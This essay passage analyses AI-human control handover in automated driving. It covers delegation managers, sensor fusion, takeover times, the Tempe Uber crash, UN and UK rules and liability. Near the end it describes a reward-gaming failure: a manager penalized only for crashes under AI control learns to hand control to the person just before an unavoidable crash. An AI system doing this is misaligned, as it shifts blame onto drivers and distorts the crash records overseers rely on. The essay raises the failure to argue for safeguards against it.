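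The remaining option is for the manager to learn cautiously on the road. The optimistic method that Balazadeh and colleagues use would be dangerous here, because it gives control to a driver where the manager has the least data about that driver. A cautious manager would try the less familiar driver only at low speed, with few other cars about and a way to stop the car if that driver fails. It could also learn from near misses, such as a breach of the distance limit, which are far more common than collisions. It would still have little data about how that driver handles fast traffic in thick fog, because it would have avoided giving the driver control there.

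### Why not combine the two views?

The 2023 manager has both drivers' views. In fog, it could fill the blind patch in the AI system's view with whatever the human can see there, producing a better view than either driver has. But it uses the two views only to decide who should drive. Giving the combined view to whoever is driving seems like a better use of the same information. This approach is called sensor fusion when the views come from sensors.

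In principle it is. Let o_H and o_A be what the human and the AI system perceive, a_H and a_A the actions they would take, and u(a | o_H, o_A) the expected result of action a given both views. Then

$$\max_a\, u(a \mid o_H, o_A) \;\ge\; \max\big\{\, u(a_H \mid o_H, o_A),\; u(a_A \mid o_H, o_A) \,\big\}$$

The left side is the best result for an ideal system that may take any action, and the right side is the best a manager can get by choosing a driver. The left side can't be lower, because the ideal system can choose either driver's action. The same holds for a whole trip if we compare complete plans instead of single actions.

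The ideal system can also succeed where both drivers would fail. Suppose there is a crossing car on 5% of approaches, and each driver perceives a faint hint that raises the probability to 30%. Both brake only above 50%, so neither brakes, and no choice of driver can prevent a collision. If the two hints are independent, each multiplies the odds by about 8.1, and together they raise the probability to

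$$\frac{\tfrac{0.05}{0.95} \times 8.14^2}{1 + \tfrac{0.05}{0.95} \times 8.14^2} \approx 78\%$$

A system with both hints would brake.

One reply is that a person can't absorb a detection instantly, which is also why advice would be of little use at the junction. But software can add a radar echo to its picture within a fraction of a second, so on its own this reply supports giving the combined view to the AI system and leaving it in control.

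That would require the AI system to have the human's view, o_H, as well. As noted at the beginning of this section, nobody can feed what a person perceives into a computer. A manager can benefit from o_H without having it, because a person who has control acts on what they see. Delegation may be the only quick way to use what the person sees.

Fusion can also spread an error. Suppose each of two sensors misses 10% of cars and reports a car on 5% of empty roads, independently of the other. A system that brakes when either sensor reports a car misses only 1% of cars, but brakes needlessly on almost 10% of empty roads. If it brakes only when both report a car, it brakes needlessly on 0.25% of empty roads but misses 19% of cars. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* recounts that Elon Musk made an argument of this kind for dropping radar, saying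 the cameras had become so good that radar only added noise. The crashes since then are a reason to doubt that this holds in glare and dust.

An ideal system would weight each sensor correctly, but a real one has to learn the weights, which may be wrong in new conditions. A manager has the same problem, and if it misjudges which driver can see, it gives the wrong one full control of the car. Delegation protects the better driver from the other's false detections only when the manager has chosen the better driver.

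The last reply is a practical one, that a driving program built for one set of cameras may be unable to accept a detection from another source, and Fuchs assumes that the drivers have finished training before the manager is added. This matters to someone who has to combine products from different suppliers, but it is a weak excuse for a carmaker that designs its own software.

The car can also act on some detections without the driver. Automatic emergency braking, which Jalopnik notes will be required on light vehicles in the United States from 2029, can stop the car whoever is in control. The case for a manager is therefore weak when both views come from machine sensors, since engineers can combine those directly. It is much stronger when one view exists only in a person's head, which is also the hardest view for the manager to check.

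## Handing control to a person in time

A manager may correctly give control to the person because only they can see the crossing car, but they still have to start driving before it arrives. The drivers in the 2023 study were always ready, so they needed no time to take over. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and warn that frequent handovers would be mentally taxing and that errors are more likely while control is passing to or from the human.

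A real driver could not have kept up with the learned manager on its busiest trips. It switched control about 30 times in 165 steps of a tenth of a second each, or about once every 0.55 seconds. If a person needs five seconds to take over, three takeovers would use up 15 of the trip's 16.5 seconds.

### Touching the wheel and being in control

Researchers use the term "takeover" for a handover from an automated system to a person. They usually time it from the warning, or from when the hazard appears if there is no warning, until the driver first brakes or steers. Averages of two or three seconds are common in driving simulators.

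Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. On average, drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the warning was a sound or a vibration. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing something else that needed their eyes. The effect of earlier takeovers suggests that people take over faster in experiments than they would on an ordinary journey. A participant expects something to happen within the hour, but the owner of a reliable car may go months without a warning.

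Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the same meta-analysis, point out that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. A startled driver can grab the wheel within a second without noticing the car coming from the left. In simulators, steering can remain unsteady for half a minute after the driver takes over. A fast response to an urgent warning is weak evidence that late warnings are safe, since the driver may have acted before understanding the scene.

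Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang note that individual times could be much longer than the averages they collected. For example, suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The average is then 2.8 seconds, but 8% of drivers need more than five seconds and 0.3% more than ten.

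Zhang and colleagues found that the average time drivers need and the spread of those times rise together, so anything that slows the typical driver probably also makes more drivers very slow. If holding a phone raises the median in the example to four seconds, 33% of drivers need more than five seconds and 3.3% need more than ten.

### The distance a handover uses up

A car moving at speed v that continues for a takeover time t and then brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of

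$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The cars in the 2023 simulator drive at up to 13.5 metres a second, with acceleration limited to 1.2 metres per second squared. If the same limit applies to braking and the takeover lasts five seconds, the car needs

$$13.5 \times 5 + \frac{13.5^2}{2 \times 1.2} = 67.5 + 75.9 \approx 143 \text{ metres}$$

This takes more than 16 seconds, because braking so gently takes 11.25 seconds. The fastest trip through the T-junction takes 16.5 seconds, so the manager would have to choose almost as soon as the trip began.

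The table shows the total distance for three braking rates: the simulator's limit, firm braking, and hard braking on a dry road.

| Takeover time | 1.2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 m | 23 m | 13 m |
| 2.5 seconds | 110 m | 57 m | 47 m |
| 5 seconds | 143 m | 90 m | 81 m |
| 10 seconds | 211 m | 158 m | 148 m |

Harder braking cuts the braking distance from 76 metres to 13, but the car still covers 67.5 metres during a five-second takeover. That takeover distance is almost half the total stopping distance with the weakest braking and more than four fifths with the hardest. Harder braking therefore shortens the stop by a much larger proportion for a driver who is already in control than for one who still has to take over.

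No manager could detect a crossing car 143 metres away in thick fog, but it may not need to, because it only has to predict which driver will be unable to see. Fog and mud usually last longer than a few seconds, so a manager can prepare the person for a junction before any other car appears. It has no such warning when a failure depends on the colour of the other car.

The car can also slow down while the person gets ready. If the AI system brakes at 1.2 metres per second squared during the five-second takeover, the car covers 52.5 metres and slows to 7.5 metres per second. Hard braking then stops it in another 4 metres, for a total of about 57 metres instead of the 81 it would need without the early braking. The person also takes over a slower car.

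### Readiness as part of the state

To allow for takeover time, the manager has to predict how well the person will drive when the hazard arrives, which depends on what they are doing now. Suppose the AI system has a 10% risk of a collision at the next junction. A person who has fully taken over has a 2% risk, and one who has not is certain to crash. With the takeover times from the log-normal example, the person's overall risk is as follows.

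| What the person is doing | 5 seconds' warning | 10 seconds' warning |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 10% | 2% |
| Holding a phone | 34% | 5% |

With ten seconds' warning, the manager should give the person control whether they are watching the road or holding a phone. With five seconds' warning, handing over control doesn't reduce the risk if the person is watching the road, and more than triples it if they are holding a phone. A manager trained on scripts in which the person is always ready would hand over control in all four cases, because it would compare only 2% with 10%.

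The manager's state therefore needs to include the time since the last handover and some measure of the person's readiness, such as whether their eyes are on the road and how long ago the warning sounded.

The time a handover takes also depends on its direction. A computer that has been running all along can take over almost immediately, while a person needs seconds. A single penalty for every switch ignores this difference. In Balazadeh and colleagues' model, the penalty depends on both the old and the new controlling agent, so designers could set it much higher for a switch to the person.

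A minimum time in control would stop the rapid switching. If the person needs five seconds to become effective, a turn that lasts three seconds is useless. But a fixed minimum would also keep a driver in control after the manager had detected that the driver could not see. It seems safer to apply the minimum to ordinary changes and let emergency braking act at any time.

Early warnings take up the driver's attention. Most alarms from the lidar monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues built were false, and a driver who received a takeover request with each one would soon stop taking them seriously. A designer could give the manager a milder action than a handover, such as a sound that prompts the driver to look up. The driver would lose little by responding to a false alarm, and could take over faster if a handover did follow.

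### When the AI system rarely fails

People watching for rare events tend to miss more of them over time, often within the first half hour. The better the AI system drives, the less there is to keep the person alert.

In research summarised by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, because people spend their effort checking work that is almost always correct. An organisation may therefore rationally delay adopting a better AI system, accept its occasional failures without human checks, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

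A simple model, which is not Bastani and Cachon's own, shows how this could happen. Suppose an employer pays a worker w per shift unless an AI error gets through. Paying attention costs the worker c in effort and catches every error, and an error occurs in a share p of shifts. An attentive worker is left with w − c and an inattentive one receives (1 − p)w on average. Attention is worthwhile for the worker only if

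$$w - c \ge (1 - p)\,w, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w \ge \frac{c}{p}$$

If the effort is worth £20 and the AI system errs in one shift in ten, the employer has to pay at least £200. If it errs in one shift in a hundred, the employer has to pay at least £2,000.

The form of the contract matters a lot. A bonus of c/p for each error caught would cost the employer only c per shift on average, however rare errors became. Employers can also plant false errors to keep people watching, but while this works for office documents, it hardly works for a car on a public road.

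Nobody pays private drivers to watch the road, but the same inequality applies if w stands for the driver's loss from a crash. As crashes become rarer, drivers are more tempted to look at a phone, especially if someone outside the car would suffer most of the harm.

A more reliable AI system can make the team safer even if the person catches a smaller share of its errors. If the system errs on 1% of trips and the person catches 90% of the errors, 0.1% of trips go wrong. If the system errs on only 0.1% of trips and the person catches half of the errors, 0.05% go wrong. If the person stopped watching altogether, the figure would be 0.1% again, no worse than before. The danger is greatest when the AI system has improved enough for people to stop watching but not enough to drive without them.

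Bastani and Cachon favour AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know when to check. Such predictability also helps a manager. If the AI system fails mainly when the sun is low, the manager can ask for the person's attention then and leave them alone for the rest of the trip.

### Skills that fade between handovers

A manager that gives the AI system every easy stretch leaves the person with little practice and only the hardest driving. If the person's skill fades as a result, the manager's records of how well they drive in fog become outdated, and it may keep choosing them based on those records. If the records are updated to reflect the decline, the manager may choose the person even less often, which would speed up the decline.

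The managers described so far cannot account for this effect, because their designers treat the person's skill as fixed. A manager that did would sometimes give the person control on a clear, quiet road, even where the AI system drives slightly better. Those trips would be a little riskier, but the practice would help the person drive better when the camera fails. Choosing the right amount of practice would require data on how quickly driving skills fade, which the simulated drivers in these studies cannot provide.

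### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

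The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, when the car was travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 metres a second. It tracked her until impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article about the crash, reports that the software reset its tracking each time it reclassified her, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. This was a recognition error, since the sensors had detected her early enough.

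The operator had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, so she took roughly a second to respond. That is fast for a takeover experiment, but even an instant response would not have stopped the car in time. Hard braking over the last second would have slowed it from about 40 mph to around 19 mph, compared with the actual impact speed of 39 mph.

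The car was about 110 metres from the point of impact at detection. Hard braking from 45 mph takes about 29 metres, which left roughly four seconds for a takeover. An immediate warning could therefore have allowed the operator to stop in time only if she took over within those four seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

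The software's changing classifications were a sign that it was not interpreting the scene reliably, and the operator's gaze, recorded by a camera inside the car, showed that she was not ready to take over. A manager would have needed both signals to determine that neither the software nor the operator could deal with the woman ahead. The best response would have been to sound a warning and start slowing down at once.

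Uber had designed the system to do almost the reverse. In an emergency, it would not brake hard to reduce the force of an impact, but relied on the operator to step in. According to *Blind Spot*, it alerted her about a fifth of a second before impact, when the car was less than 4 metres away. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

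Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one less than five months earlier. It also reported Uber's claim that its revised software would have identified the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. She had been supervising for 19 minutes and was on her second lap of the same route. The NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or taken effective steps against it.

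### When neither driver should continue

The manager that Fuchs and colleagues trained cannot stop the car when both drivers would fail. Even if they added that option, their reward would not encourage stopping. A trip that ends safely short of its goal counts as a failure, just as a crash does, and waiting by the roadside would add to the time penalty.

A better design would give the manager three choices: the human, the AI system, or a stop. Stopping is also risky, particularly in fog, where another car may hit the stationary one from behind. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 100, and a stop carries a penalty of 5 for the delay plus a 2% risk of a collision, for an expected total of 7. The manager should then stop whenever the human and the AI system each have a collision risk above 7%. In the earlier example, it should stop at the foggy junction, where the human had a 43% risk and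 the AI system 9%.

Slowing down may be enough to avoid a collision. At 13.5 metres a second, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes hard needs 26.5 metres to stop, so a person who can see only 20 metres will hit a stationary obstacle. At 11 metres a second, or about 40 km/h, the same driver needs just under 20 metres. However thick the fog, the scripted drivers in the simulator accelerate to the speed limit for their stretch of road unless they detect an obstacle. Neither driver could survive some of the cases, but a lower speed might have made some of those survivable.

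Stopping also relies on sensors. Braking in the lane requires little knowledge of the surroundings, but pulling over requires a clear view of the side of the road. If a side camera is failing, the car may have to either stop in moving traffic or pull over without a clear enough view to do so safely.

### Takeover requests and stopping under UN rules

International rules already require some automated cars to stop when nobody takes over. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN body that oversees vehicle standards, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, records that amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h and added lane changes.

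When the system reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. It must also suspend whatever the driver was watching on the car's own screens, according to a UNECE version of the regulation. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally slowing to a stop at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, except after a severe failure.

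At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². The system therefore has to keep driving safely for up to about half a kilometre after asking for help. In the invented example, ten seconds is too short for 0.3% of drivers who are watching the road and 3.3% of those holding a phone.

This protects against drivers who respond slowly but not against silent failures, which trigger no demand. The regulation also requires the driver to switch the system on deliberately, so it does not cover a manager that takes control from a person because the AI system can see better.

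Separate rules apply to cars whose drivers are supposed to keep watching the road, such as the Teslas in the visibility investigation. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers this kind of assistance in the countries that apply it. UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2024), the text behind it, treats these systems as helping with the driving without taking it over, so the driver remains responsible throughout.

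In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving in general. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that they exclude assisted systems and require manufacturers to show that a car poses no unreasonable risk. There are two versions because countries belong to different treaties. The version for the 1958 treaty, draft Regulation 185, was not yet in force in October 2026. The United Nations (2026) received it on 28 July and will treat it as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of being notified.

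The new rules come closest to making readiness a condition of handover. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, when a feature needs a "fallback user", the system must verify that the person is ready before transferring control. If the feature doesn't need a fallback user, the car must reach safety by itself.

National rules still differ. The United States backed the global rules under a treaty that does not require it to recognise other countries' approvals, and its regulator is taking comments until July 2027 on an update to voluntary guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *US Activity on Update to the Automated Driving System Guidance*. China is preparing mandatory standards with stronger requirements for user training and information, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*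 (2026).

### Who answers for a bad delegation

The NTSB does not assign blame, but it found that the operator, Uber, the pedestrian and Arizona's transport department all contributed to the Tempe crash. Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

A manager makes it harder to hold the driver responsible, because they may not have chosen to be in control. If the manager gives the driver only two seconds to avoid a crash, they are formally in control but have no real chance to act, so responsibility belongs mainly with the company that designed the manager. The case against the driver is much stronger if they had ten seconds and a loud warning but kept watching a film.

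Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an authorised system drives, but only until the system has asked them to take over and a set transition period has passed. The length of that period therefore determines who is held responsible for a crash. If it were based on the average takeover time, many people would lose this protection for being only slightly slower than average.

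Such rules can also tempt a designer to have the system hand over control just before a crash. US crash-reporting rules reduce this temptation by counting an automated system as involved if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A similar problem can arise in training. A manager penalized only for crashes under the AI system's control would learn to give the person the wheel whenever a crash seemed unavoidable, so it has to be penalized for every crash, whoever is in control.

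Investigators can judge a delegation only if the car has recorded the information the manager had. A proposal from May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have cars store pictures from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. If a manager decided to hand over control and a collision followed ten seconds later, the pictures would start three seconds too late to show the basis for that decision.
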